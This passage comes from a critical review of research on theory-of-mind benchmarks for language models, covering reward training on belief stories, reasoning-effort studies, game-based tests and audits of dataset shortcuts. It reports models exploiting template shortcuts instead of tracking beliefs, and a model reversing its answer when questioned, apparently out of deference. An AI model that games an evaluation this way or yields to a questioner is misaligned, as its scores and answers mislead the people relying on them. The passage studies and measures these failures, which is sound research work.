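Four of Lu and colleagues' five tests came from the programs that generated their training stories. The fifth, ToMi, came from elsewhere but is closely related to them. Hi-ToM's script adapts the 2018 script that ToMi was designed to replace, and all of these stories consist of sentences in which someone enters a room, moves an object to a container, or exits. The gains on ToMi are evidence of transfer, but only to similar stories.

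The fourth-order test may have reused stories from training. Hi-ToM's script writes five questions about each story, one for each order from zero to four. Lu and colleagues generated 3,000 questions, 600 per order, which would come from 600 stories if they kept that grouping. They set aside the fourth-order questions and drew 2,000 training questions from the other 2,400, so nearly every story in the fourth-order test would also have appeared in training with a lower-order question. They report 900 different training stories, which is consistent with about 600 from Hi-ToM and 300 from ExploreToM.

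Knowing the answers to those easier questions would have helped with the fourth-order ones. The third-order question names three of the four people in the fourth-order question. In a single scene without claims, the first of the four to leave is one of those three in 75% of cases, and both questions then have the same answer. It is unclear whether a model can memorise answers for 600 stories in two passes, and reward training with a very low learning rate makes this less likely.

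Sarangi and Salam's mix of Hi-ToM and ExploreToM most closely resembles Lu and colleagues' training data. The model trained on this mix scored over 80% on both datasets. It scored 61.2% on OpenToM, two points above the untrained model, and 24.0% on FANToM's two-option questions, three points below the untrained model. If Lu and colleagues had tested on OpenToM or FANToM, they would probably have found little transfer too.

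Sarangi and Salam trained one model size, apparently once per mix, on at most 2,700 questions. Their title refers to small language models in general, but the experiments show only that this amount and kind of training didn't transfer in a 7B model. Training on other stories might give better results, and Zhong and colleagues later used data they had checked for shortcuts.

### The 2026 version

In July 2026, Sarangi and Salam (2026) published a revised paper, *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?*, in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is another name for reward training. The title is now a question, and according to the subtitle, the study investigates generalization "through the False-Belief Task".

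| | July 2025 preprint | July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out scores during training | no change, or a decline | occasional gains at unpredictable points |
| Do those gains extend to other held-out tests? | (no gains reported) | no |
| What the models learned | dataset patterns, described as "hacking" | "likely" narrow overfitting |

The later version's main conclusion is still that small models struggle to develop a general theory of mind through reward training, and that what they learn does not transfer to tests with different characteristics. But it also reports that held-out scores sometimes go up.

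Those occasional gains matter for how researchers choose checkpoints. Suppose a researcher saves ten checkpoints, tests each on OpenToM and reports the best. With 600 questions, the sampling error is about two points, and if the errors were independent, the best of ten equally good checkpoints would score about three points above its true accuracy. A real but unstable gain would add to this. The researcher would then report transfer, although another test might show none. In their preprint, Sarangi and Salam avoided this problem by choosing checkpoints on validation questions from the training datasets, though they could have passed over a checkpoint that transferred better. A fair test needs one held-out dataset for choosing the checkpoint and another for reporting the result.

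### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

All of the tests so far ask a model to say what someone believes or knows. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* that this is the wrong thing to measure. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to that agent. People who can predict a partner's behaviour normally act on the prediction, so psychologists can test the first ability and assume the second. Riemer and colleagues think researchers should not make this assumption about language models.

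Their simplest example is Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that plays the same move for 100 rounds. They measure prediction by how often the model names the opponent's next move, and adaptation by regret, the reward a player loses by not playing the best response:

regret per round = (1/T) × Σ (reward of the best response − reward the model got)

where T is the number of rounds. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against constant Rock, the best response earns 1 every round. A player that chooses evenly among the three moves earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1.

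| Player | Predicts the opponent's move | Regret if it acted on its predictions | Regret in actual play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.119 | 0.857 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| A simple learning program with a lookup table | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |

Llama 2 70B almost always predicted its opponent's next move correctly, but it played little better than at random. Choosing each move equally often is the textbook strategy against an unknown opponent because nobody can exploit it, but it gives up the chance to beat an opponent whose strategy never changes.

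These are old models, and the prediction task is very easy because nobody in the game has a false belief and a player can predict a repeated move just by counting. The experiment therefore shows that a model can make a correct prediction without acting on it, but not that any of these models could track beliefs. Riemer and colleagues also did not test models after reward training on stories. Sarangi and Salam's FANToM result makes it less likely that such training would help, since a gain that doesn't extend from choosing between two options to giving a list is unlikely to extend to choosing an action.

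Riemer and colleagues are less worried than Sarangi and Salam about how a model gets its answers. They write that a model might predict a partner perfectly from something that merely correlates with the partner's reasons, and that this would not matter in practice. This is reasonable as long as the correlation holds. In Hi-ToM, the object's location when the first character leaves correlates very well with fourth-order beliefs, but it would be of little use in a dialogue where people come and go.

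Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on this distinction in *Beyond Sally-Anne*. Two copies of a model must pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Such a choice is called a Schelling point, an option that people settle on because each expects the other to find it obvious. In one game, the first player is a tailor and the second a surgeon, and the right choice among "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches" depends on what each player knows.

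| What the players know | Expected choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | stitches | It fits both professions |
| Only the tailor knows the other's profession, and both are aware of this | scalpel | The surgeon has only their own profession to go on, so the tailor should adapt |
| Neither knows the other's profession, and both are aware of this | bicycle | It favours neither profession |

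Fourteen models each played 90 games. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored close to 100% in the first two conditions. Most of the others scored about 20% to 30% in the second, where two players choosing at random would both pick the right word about 6% of the time. In the third condition, even Gemini struggled unless prompted to think about what the other player knew. Many failures came from errors about who knew what, but in many others the models tracked both players' knowledge correctly in their reasoning and still chose different words.

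Rocca and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning models on static stories is unlikely to build the skills the game requires, and suggest training them through interaction instead. Their experiment doesn't test this because none of its models were trained on belief stories. It does include an ordinary Qwen2.5 7B, the same size and family as Sarangi and Salam's model, so running the game on Qwen2.5 7B before and after reward training would be a straightforward next step.

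Rocca and colleagues describe their study as a pilot, with only ten sets of professions and words. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote those sets and graded the models' reasoning. It was also one of the players, so it may have had an advantage in choosing among word associations it had written. The expected answer in the third condition is also open to dispute. A tailor who sees "scalpel" and "stitches" in the list could reasonably infer that the other player is a surgeon and choose "stitches", but the game counts this as a mistake.

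## February 2025 to October 2026: whether longer reasoning raises accuracy

Some commercial models, including OpenAI's o1, o3 and o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1, and the Qwen3 models in thinking mode, write a long reasoning trace before they answer any question. Their developers trained these reasoning models by reward mostly on maths and code, where a program can check the answer, whereas Lu and colleagues and Sarangi and Salam trained their models on belief stories. Testing the commercial models can still show whether written reasoning helps with belief questions. If answering a belief question requires working out who saw what, more room to reason should raise the score.

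### Effort settings

Reasoning effort is a setting or token budget that controls how much a model writes before it answers. In *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) tested o1 and o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort. They used four benchmarks: FANToM, from earlier work also led by Hyunwoo Kim; a reworded version of ToMi; BigToM, which has short stories about one person's beliefs and desires; and MMToM-QA, which has questions about what somebody searching a house believes and wants.

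| Model and effort | ToMi, false belief | ToMi, true belief | ToMi, average | BigToM | FANToM | MMToM-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, low | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% | 99.2% | 28.3% | 76.5% |
| o1, medium | 96.0% | 45.5% | 70.8% | 98.8% | 30.2% | 76.0% |
| o1, high | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% | 98.8% | 37.9% | 76.5% |
| o3-mini, low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% | 95.2% | 0.0% | 55.0% |
| o3-mini, medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% | 97.2% | 1.9% | 69.0% |
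| o3-mini, high | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% | 97.2% | 1.9% | 71.5% |

More reasoning effort helped o1 on ToMi. In Kim and colleagues' table, low effort gave o1 its lowest score on FANToM, although they write that low effort was best on all three tests other than ToMi. The FANToM score counts a conversation only if the model answers every question about it correctly, so the rise from 28.3% to 37.9% amounts to a few conversations out of 64. On BigToM and MMToM-QA, the settings differ by a single question.

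o3-mini's average on ToMi barely changed, but its answers changed a great deal. In a true-belief question, the character saw the object move and knows where it is. At high effort, o3-mini got 71.5% of these wrong, presumably by naming the old container, while getting nearly every false-belief question right. It seems to have treated most stories as Sally-Anne tests, whether or not a character had missed the move. ChatGPT made the same mistake in 2023 about Natalie, who never left the room. o1's score on true-belief questions rose from 37.0% to 49.0%, although Kim and colleagues describe the decline on these questions as a general effect of effort.

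### Thought-tracing

Kim and colleagues' own method, thought-tracing, structures the reasoning from outside the model. It borrows from sequential Monte Carlo, a statistical technique that follows something hidden by keeping several guesses and reweighting them as evidence arrives. Here the guesses are sentences about what one character is thinking, and a language model writes and weighs them:

1. It separates the character's actions and remarks from everything else in the text.
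2. For each point in the story, it writes down what the character perceived.
3. It writes four hypotheses about the character's thoughts and gives each a weight of ¼.
4. As the story moves on, it updates each hypothesis to fit what has happened.
5. When the character acts, it rates how likely that action would be under each hypothesis, choosing from six options between "very likely (around 90%)" and "very unlikely (below 10%)".
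6. If one or two hypotheses hold most of the weight, it draws four new ones from the old set in proportion to their weights. If they have become too similar, it paraphrases them.
7. It summarises the weighted hypotheses at each point and inserts the summaries into the story.

The model that answers the question then reads the annotated story. The weight in step 5 is

weight of hypothesis i = p(action | hypothesis i, story so far) / the sum of the same quantity over all four hypotheses

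In one of the printed examples, David looks through kitchen cabinets for an object and then opens the stove. Suppose one of four equally weighted hypotheses is that he thinks the object is in the stove, and that opening the stove has probability 0.9 under that hypothesis and 0.1 under each of the others. The weights then become 0.75, 0.083, 0.083 and 0.083. The effective number of hypotheses, usually calculated as 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, is 1.7. This is below the method's threshold of 2, so the method would draw a new set of hypotheses.

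| | ToMi | FANToM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answering directly | 59.5% | 11.1% |
| GPT-4o, told to think step by step | 67.0% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o with thought-tracing | 76.0% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4o with both | 74.3% | 54.7% |
| o1, high effort | 73.0% | 37.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.3% | 37.9% |

On ToMi, GPT-4o with thought-tracing also produced far fewer tokens than o3-mini, R1, or o1 at medium and high effort. On MMToM-QA, GPT-4o with thought-tracing and step-by-step prompting matched the 69.0% that o3-mini scored at medium effort, using less than half the tokens. But the accuracy gains are less uniform than Kim and colleagues claim. Llama 3.3's score on MMToM-QA fell from 47.0% to 44.0% with thought-tracing alone.

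When the researchers removed step 2, the record of what the character perceived, GPT-4o lost 16.2 points on ToMi and 17.0 on FANToM. When they removed the weights, it lost 4.2 points on ToMi and none on FANToM. Most of the benefit on belief questions therefore came from writing down who saw what, an explicit form of belief tracking. Letting the model correct its earlier hypotheses as it went along lowered the score in eight of nine comparisons.

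### Reasoning models and their counterparts

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (February 2026) compared reasoning models with models from the same companies that answer without a long trace. Each cell below gives the ordinary model's score, then the reasoning model's.

| Pair | Hi-ToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 60.7% → 54.7% | 82.2% → 79.2% | 79.7% → 80.3% |
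| GPT-4o → o3 | 60.7% → 74.7% | 82.2% → 81.7% | 79.7% → 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 69.4% → 54.9% | 78.2% → 74.9% | 76.3% → 80.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off → on | 55.8% → 48.1% | 70.5% → 64.8% | 67.4% → 72.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 58.6% → 68.0% | 73.2% → 71.4% | 75.4% → 77.5% |

The reasoning model scored higher in every pair on ToMBench and lower in every pair on ToMATO, though often by only a point or two. Results on Hi-ToM were mixed. The Qwen3 rows are the cleanest comparison because both modes use the same weights, whereas GPT-4o and o3 differ in many ways besides reasoning.

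Hi-ToM's scores by order show where the reasoning models lost ground.

| Model | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.9% | 69.2% | 57.1% | 40.8% | 38.3% |
| o3 | 99.6% | 91.2% | 73.3% | 62.5% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97.9% | 65.0% | 60.0% | 63.3% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.8% | 76.2% | 50.8% | 29.2% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 84.6% | 66.7% | 52.9% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
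| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 85.0% | 67.9% | 42.1% | 24.6% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 97.1% | 62.9% | 54.6% | 37.9% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 100.0% | 77.5% | 60.0% | 57.9% | 44.6% |

On first-order questions, every reasoning model beat its non-reasoning counterpart, including o4-mini, which scored 73.1%. By the fourth order, R1 was 41 points behind V3. But V3's scores hardly fall between the second and fourth orders, which is odd for a model that tracks beliefs with occasional mistakes. V3 may have gained some points by ignoring the names in the question, a shortcut that loses fewer points at the deeper orders. If so, the 41-point gap overstates how much better V3 tracks fourth-order beliefs than R1.

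The researchers also counted how many questions each mode of Qwen3-32B got right. On the fourth-order questions, both modes were right on 58, only the thinking mode on 49, and only the non-thinking mode on 39. They conclude that the modes have complementary strengths and that a model should choose how much to reason for each question. Always choosing the right mode would give at most 146 correct answers out of 240, or 61%, compared with 45% for the better mode alone. If the two modes' successes were unrelated, they would have shared about 43 correct answers, not many fewer than the 58 observed. Much of the difference in which questions they got right could therefore be luck, which a model could not use to choose between them.

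### Effort, length and the output limit

On Hi-ToM, o3 scored 83.8% at the lowest reasoning effort setting and 69.3% at the highest. With 1,200 questions, that drop is far too large to be sampling error. The effort setting made almost no difference on ToMATO or ToMBench.

R1's wrong answers on Hi-ToM also came with long traces, mostly 8,000 to 10,000 characters, and more often on the deeper questions. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* calls this "reasoning collapse". Lu and colleagues use the same phrase for nearly the opposite pattern, in which traces shrink while accuracy rises.

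Longer traces on wrong answers don't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors, because a hard question can produce both a long trace and a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues found the same association on ToMi, where R1 changed its line of thought an average of 9.7 times in wrong responses and 6.2 times in right ones. On MMToM-QA, the two averages were almost equal.

The researchers therefore stopped the open models' reasoning at a fixed number of tokens and made them answer. With a limit of 1,500 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 70.6% on Hi-ToM, compared with 48.1% when it reasoned freely and 55.8% with thinking off. The gain on ToMATO was small, with Qwen3-32B rising from 71.4% to 72.8% with a limit of 1,000 tokens. The best limit varied with the model and the test.

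The study's limit on output length may explain why long reasoning appears to do harm. Wherever a model allowed it, the researchers capped the output at 2,048 tokens. At four or five characters per token, that is 8,000 to 10,000 characters, the range where R1's errors are concentrated. A model that hits the cap before it names a container gets no credit, so some of the long wrong answers may be unfinished. The same could be true of o3 at high effort if the cap applied to its hidden reasoning, which OpenAI normally counts as output.

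Qwen3-32B did best on Hi-ToM with a limit of 2,000 tokens. If the 2,048-token cap also applied there, the limit would shorten the reasoning by at most 48 tokens but would guarantee an answer. Rerunning the study with a much higher cap, or counting how many of the long wrong responses contain an answer, would show how much of the effect remains.

The results of the study's other intervention fit either explanation. It ends the reasoning and asks for an answer when the model is about to write "wait" for the third time, a word reasoning models often write before rechecking something. On Hi-ToM this raised Qwen3-8B from 48.1% to 55.7% and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's outputs from 57.1% to 70.1%, but it barely changed Qwen3-32B's score. On ToMBench, three of the five models gained 0.1 or 0.2 points, and the other two lost 0.4 and 2.9.

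### Taking away the answer options

When the researchers removed Hi-ToM's 15 answer options and asked for the container directly, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 69.1% for R1 and from 48.1% to 62.9% for Qwen3-8B with thinking on. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. The researchers conclude that reasoning models use the options as a shortcut, looking for reasons to support a listed container instead of following the story. In the traces they print, the model follows the events in order without the options but jumps between containers with them.

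A list of 15 container options also gives the model more to write about, so more traces may have been short enough to finish once it was removed. Comparing trace lengths with and without the list would test this.

Hiding the options until the model had finished reasoning also raised scores on Hi-ToM, but it didn't help on ToMATO or ToMBench. Many questions in those two benchmarks have reasonable answers that aren't among the options. For instance, when a model was asked why one girl smiles at another while they watch other children play, it reasoned that the smile might mean they agreed to go to the park, which was not one of the listed answers.

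The researchers suggest that reasoning helps less with theory of mind than with maths because social questions are ambiguous and the intermediate steps are hard to check. Their results do not fit this explanation well. Accuracy fell most on Hi-ToM, where a script computes every character's belief and a reader can check each step. The reasoning effort setting barely affected accuracy on ToMATO, where the answers depend on what role-playing models wrote about their feelings.

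### Reasoning models on altered stories

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (January 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about reasoning. It used a small set of psychological tests rather than a large dataset, and included new stories modelled on Ullman's 2023 alterations, which later models may have seen in training. The researchers could switch thinking off only in Claude, Anthropic's model, so only Claude could be compared directly with and without it.

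A response earned full marks if both the answer and the reasoning were right, and half marks if the reasoning was nearly right or the model changed its answer when asked why. Most stories had two questions, and the table averages their scores.

| Alteration | Claude, thinking | Claude, no thinking | GPT-5, high effort | Grok 3 mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toys in a see-through box labelled as shoes | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
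| A driver who cannot read a road sign | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| A friend says to ignore the label | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| The character wrote the wrong label himself | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| A flower moved between transparent containers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| A flower moved from on top of a chest to on top of a suitcase | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
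| A phone call tells the character about the move | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Claude averaged 0.71 on the 14 questions with thinking and 0.50 without. Both modes scored perfectly on the unaltered Sally-Anne stories, so the difference came from the altered ones. On another test, with long stories and nested mental states, Claude scored 100% with thinking and 92% without.

The paper argues that reasoning makes a model more stable without giving it a new ability. In one example, Jake puts toys in a box, closes it and writes "nike shoes" on the label. Without reasoning first, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer and explained that Jake had just put the toys there. The model evidently could reach the right answer but didn't on the first attempt. But its reply began by agreeing that the researchers were right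 to question it, so it may have taken "why?" as a sign that it had made a mistake. Asking the same question after correct answers would show how often it abandons those too.

The paper also relies on a 2025 finding by Yang Yue and colleagues that reward-trained models mostly find, more reliably, solutions their base model could already reach. Claude with thinking off can't test this, because it is not the base model that Anthropic started from. The researchers suggest comparing a reasoning model with its base model using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If the base model is right with probability p on each attempt,

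pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model that is right one time in ten would have a pass@32 of 97%, meaning a 97% chance that at least one of 32 attempts is right. If reward training only adds stability, the base model's pass@k should catch up with the reasoning model's as k grows.

Counting a question as solved if any of several sampled answers is correct can be misleading for belief questions, because random guessing scores well. With two containers, as in ToMi, eight random guesses include the right one 99.6% of the time. With Hi-ToM's 15 options, 32 random guesses include the right one 89% of the time. The test would have to grade the reasoning as well as the chosen container.

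The two flower stories, which nearly every model got wrong, may be partly flawed. In Ullman's version with the cat on top of the containers, John looks around the room. In the new version, Adu only comes back and enters, and the question is where he will look for the flower. A reader could reasonably answer with the place he left it, since he may not have looked around yet.

For further support, the paper reprints Kim and colleagues' benchmark scores and concludes that reasoning models do better than most ordinary ones. Kim and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures. The reprinted table omits the rows where ordinary models reason step by step. On FANToM, telling GPT-4o to think step by step raised its score from 11.1% to 40.7%. o1 scored 37.9% at high effort, so special training for reasoning brought no large gain over step-by-step prompting there.

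*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* reports that step-by-step prompts also raised accuracy on Hi-ToM, from 66.5% to 72.3% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 52.5% to 64.7% for Qwen3-32B without thinking. The starting scores are three to six points below those in the study's main comparison, so the true gains may be smaller.

### How the budget can reverse an effect

Comparing a model with thinking on and off can mislead, because the effect can depend on how much thinking the model is allowed. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of inference, asking reasoning models what a speaker means by a sentence like "Some boys play". People usually take it to mean that not all of them do, though it would still be true if they all did. With a budget of 128 thinking tokens, Qwen3-8B chose the everyday meaning 37.2 percentage points more often than with thinking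 off. At 512 tokens the difference was only 5.1 points, and at 1,024 the model chose the everyday meaning 21.8 points less often than with thinking off.

If accuracy on belief questions also peaks at an intermediate reasoning length, a study that compares no reasoning with unlimited reasoning would miss the peak. Two studies could also reach opposite conclusions because they tested different lengths.

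The direction of the effect also depends on the model. Turning thinking on made DeepSeek-V4, a 2026 release, choose the everyday meaning of "some" more often, by 8.9 points in its Pro version and 16.9 in Flash. All the belief-question results above come from models released in 2024 and 2025, so the effort settings of newer models may behave differently.

### Why more reasoning might not help

Longer reasoning may not help because the questions take only a few steps to answer. In the first scene of the tangerine story, the first-departure rule gives the answer to even a fourth-order question in two steps, and writing more after that adds nothing. This accounts for scores that level off as effort rises, like o1's on BigToM and MMToM-QA, but not for scores that fall.

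Another explanation is that mistakes accumulate in long traces. If each sentence has a 1% chance of introducing a mistake that changes the answer, and the model never corrects one, a 20-sentence trace ends correctly 82% of the time and a 100-sentence trace 37% of the time. Rechecking is supposed to prevent this, but thought-tracing did slightly worse when the model could revise its earlier hypotheses. The two explanations are compatible, since mistakes do the most damage when a model keeps writing after it has everything it needs.

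Kim and colleagues favour a third explanation, that training on maths and code doesn't carry over to social reasoning. On FANToM, R1 and o1 did no better than GPT-4o with a step-by-step prompt, which supports this. But every reasoning model beat its counterpart on first-order Hi-ToM questions, which counts against it. Something in the training, or at least in the habit of writing out steps, does help with simple belief questions. Reward training on belief stories may also make written reasoning more useful. Zhong and colleagues found that, on stories they had checked for shortcuts, models trained to reason before answering outscored both reward-trained models that didn't reason first and models fine-tuned on answers alone.

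No experiment described so far separates the three, but combining two existing methods would. The first is to train two copies of one open model by reward, one on maths and one on belief stories. The second, the other technique in Kou and colleagues' study, is to cut each copy's own trace at successive points and make it answer at each cut. Forcing an answer also removes the output cap as a cause.

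| Explanation | Answers at successive cuts | Maths-trained copy against belief-trained copy |
|---|---|---|
| The answer needs few steps | become right early and stay right | similar |
| Long traces lose the thread | right early, then wrong | both get worse |
| Maths training doesn't carry over | depend on the training | only the belief-trained copy keeps its gains |
| The output cap cut traces off | right to the end, though the uncut trace never names an answer | similar |

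The stories should vary the number of events that bear on the answer independently of the question's order, meaning how many nested beliefs it asks about. In Hi-ToM the two vary together, and the answers to higher-order questions are easier to guess. A drop in accuracy on fourth-order questions could therefore mean that the model failed to track four nested beliefs, or that its reasoning led it away from a location it could have guessed correctly.

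## June 2026: measuring the shortcuts in the training stories

Sarangi and Salam suspected that Hi-ToM's templates gave away the answers to deeply nested questions, but they didn't work out how. Zhong and colleagues came to suspect the same thing from their own training runs. Their model scored above 95% on third- and fourth-order Hi-ToM questions and 89.5% on the lower orders, but its traces made little sense. When asked where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks some beans are, it worked out what Jack had seen and gave that as the answer, without considering Nathan or Emma. The researchers then read the stories and found a rule that answered nearly every deep question. They searched eight datasets for similar rules and published the results at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

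### How the audit works

The audit starts with a small sample of questions and correct answers, balanced across question type, order and answer. A language model reads the sample and proposes rules that might predict the answers. The researchers write each rule as a short program that learns nothing, and run it on a separate set of questions. A rule counts as a shortcut if

accuracy of the rule − max(1/K, accuracy of always giving the commonest answer) ≥ 0.2

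where K is the number of options. The gain must also be statistically significant, with p below 0.05. On balanced two-option questions, a rule therefore needs to be right 70% of the time. With Hi-ToM's 15 options, about 27% could be enough. The researchers repeat the procedure three times, and one successful rule is enough to fail a dataset.

A separate check looks for clues in the wording. It uses surface features of the answer options, such as their length or how much they overlap with the story. For each feature Z, the researchers calculate its mutual information with Y, which records whether the option is correct:

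I(Z;Y) = Σ p(z,y) log [p(z,y) / (p(z) p(y))]

They divide this by the entropy of Y, the uncertainty about which options are correct. The result is 0 if the feature gives no information about the answer and 1 if it fully determines the answer. A dataset fails if the average over all features is 0.15 or more.

ExploreToM, FANToM, ToMi and Hi-ToM failed the audit. OpenToM and ToMATO passed, as did MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM, which combine text with video.

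### What the rules exploit

| Dataset | Rule | Questions it applies to | Accuracy on those questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploreToM | Name the only room in the story | "In which room …?" (58% of the dataset) | 98% |
| ExploreToM | Name the last container mentioned | containers (the other 42%) | 72% |
| ToMi | Name the last container | those with "really" or "now" | 100% |
| ToMi | Name the first container | those with "beginning" | 98% |
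| FANToM | Answer yes if the person's name appears in the shortened dialogue | "Does … know …?" | 85% |
| FANToM | Reject the option containing "does not provide" | two-option questions of fact | 100% |
| Hi-ToM | Give the object's location when the outermost person leaves | all | 95% (99% on orders 3 and 4) |

Together, the two ExploreToM rules score 0.58 × 0.98 + 0.42 × 0.72 = 87%. Adding a rule that names the first container raises this to 91%. For comparison, GPT-4o scored 67% on ExploreToM in tests by Lu and colleagues.

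The room rule works because many of these stories happen in one room. In the backstage story, the only room is the tent, so a model can answer a question about what Abigail thinks Kayla will do without reading about either of them. The container rule works whenever the person in question saw the last move. In one story that Lu and colleagues print, Brody puts a typewriter in a cardboard box while Lucas secretly watches. Evelyn and Lucas then come in, and Evelyn moves the typewriter to a plastic storage bin. The question is where Evelyn will search for it. She put it in the bin herself, so the secret watching makes no difference to the answer. ExploreToM's generator chose stories because they were hard for one language model, but naming the last container can still give the right answer.

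Lu and colleagues had already noticed another regularity in ExploreToM. The right answer is "yes" for 22% of the questions and "no" for only 4%, so always answering "yes" would be right on 85% of the yes-or-no questions. They therefore left those questions out of training. The audit could not detect this pattern on those questions alone, because its baseline is always giving the most common answer.

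The ToMi rules, by contrast, are the correct way to answer the questions they cover, because the last container is where the object really is and the first is where it was at the beginning. Neither kind of question involves anyone's beliefs. Zhong and colleagues report that the two rules reach 75% on the whole dataset, but they do not report results for the belief questions separately. If half the questions were factual and a program guessed between two containers on the rest, it would score about 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 74.5%. If a third were factual, it would score 66%. The 75% could therefore include little or no success beyond guessing on belief questions. It also makes the fine-tuned models' ToMi scores of 76% to 81% less impressive, since two rules about wording score almost as high.

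FANToM's name rule is close to belief tracking, because a name in the relevant part of the dialogue suggests that the person was there when the fact came up. The "does not provide" rule applies to questions of fact, where the fuller answer is right. A model that also applied it to questions about someone who missed the fact would get them wrong, as Sarangi and Salam's untrained model mostly did.

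These cases show a weakness in the audit's definition of a shortcut. Zhong and colleagues list "last-seen location" as a candidate rule. For a first-order question, finding where a character last saw the object is belief tracking, at least if nobody tells the character anything afterwards. The audit would still count it as a shortcut, because it tests whether a short program can find the answers, not whether the program uses what the characters saw. The program that writes Hi-ToM's answer key would also make the dataset fail the audit, because it would score 100%.

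This affects one of the paper's main conclusions, that questions about beliefs are especially prone to shortcuts and questions about intentions much less so. Belief questions about templated stories are easy to solve with a program, whether or not it uses a shortcut. Intentions are harder to program, so questions about them are more likely to pass the test for shortcuts. The conclusion is still useful for choosing training data, because training on a dataset that a short rule can solve does little to make a model learn anything else.

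### The Hi-ToM rule, as worded

Zhong's co-author Shao-Yuan Lo described the Hi-ToM rule in a November 2025 talk. According to his slides, the answer is always the object's location when the outermost person leaves, "regardless of what happens afterward". The outermost person is presumably the first one named in the question, such as Avery in "Where does Avery think Lily thinks the tangerine is?"

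This rule fails on the first scene of the tangerine story. Avery leaves last, when the tangerine is in the blue crate, but Lily last saw it in the red bottle. The rule also fails on the tomato story that Lu and colleagues print.

| Question | Outermost person leaves | First departure | Belief tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangerine, first scene: Avery on Lily | blue crate | red bottle | red bottle |
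| Tangerine, first scene: Lily on Avery | red bottle | red bottle | red bottle |
| Tangerine, whole story: Oliver on Chloe on Lily on Avery | blue pantry or red drawer | blue pantry | blue pantry |
| Tomato: Gracie on William on Benjamin on Ella | red bucket | red envelope | red envelope |

The third row has two possible answers for the outermost person because Oliver leaves the playroom three times, and the wording doesn't specify which departure counts.

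Taking the innermost person instead doesn't fix the rule, which then gives the right answer for Avery on Lily but the wrong one for Lily on Avery.

Under the same assumptions as before, a single scene with no claims in which each of five people moves the object half the time, the rule as worded should be right on 100% of first-order questions, 65% of second-order, 51% of third-order and 43% of fourth-order. The rule is right when the outermost person is the first of those named to leave, which happens in 1 case out of k for a question of order k. Otherwise it is right only if nobody moved the object in between. The reported accuracy instead rises with order, reaching 99% on the third and fourth orders.

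The first-departure rule would always be right under these assumptions, so it is a natural guess at what the researchers actually scored. But it can't explain 99% on the whole dataset either, because half of Hi-ToM's stories contain claims. He and colleagues print one in which William, Jack and Charlotte all leave a hall while a carrot is in a red basket, and Charlotte then publicly claims that it is in a green envelope. The question is where Charlotte thinks Jack thinks Hannah thinks William thinks the carrot is. Under the dataset's conventions, William trusts Charlotte because she left after him, and everyone knows this, so the answer should be the green envelope, but both rules give the red basket.

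The researchers may have scored a more careful rule than the one they describe, or tested it on stories with few public claims. The paper gives the rule only in words, so finding out which happened would require the code that produced the score. The rule's accuracy is also easy to measure again, because the generator code in *Hi-ToM_Dataset* can produce any number of new stories with correct answers. Running both rules on a few thousand of them, with separate scores for each order and for stories with public claims, would show how accurate each rule is.

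Until someone does this, the 99% is good evidence that some short program solves the deeper questions, but weak evidence about which one.

### Cues weak enough to pass

A dataset that passes can still contain useful cues. Suppose that the questions have two options, each equally likely to be right, and that the longer option is right 68% of the time. Choosing it beats chance by 0.18, which is under the limit of 0.2. Before looking at the lengths, the uncertainty about an option is 1 bit. Afterwards it is

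−0.68 log₂ 0.68 − 0.32 log₂ 0.32 = 0.90 bits

so the normalised mutual information is about 0.10, which is under the limit of 0.15. On a test of 1,000 questions, 68% would be 11 standard errors above chance, but significance alone doesn't fail a dataset.

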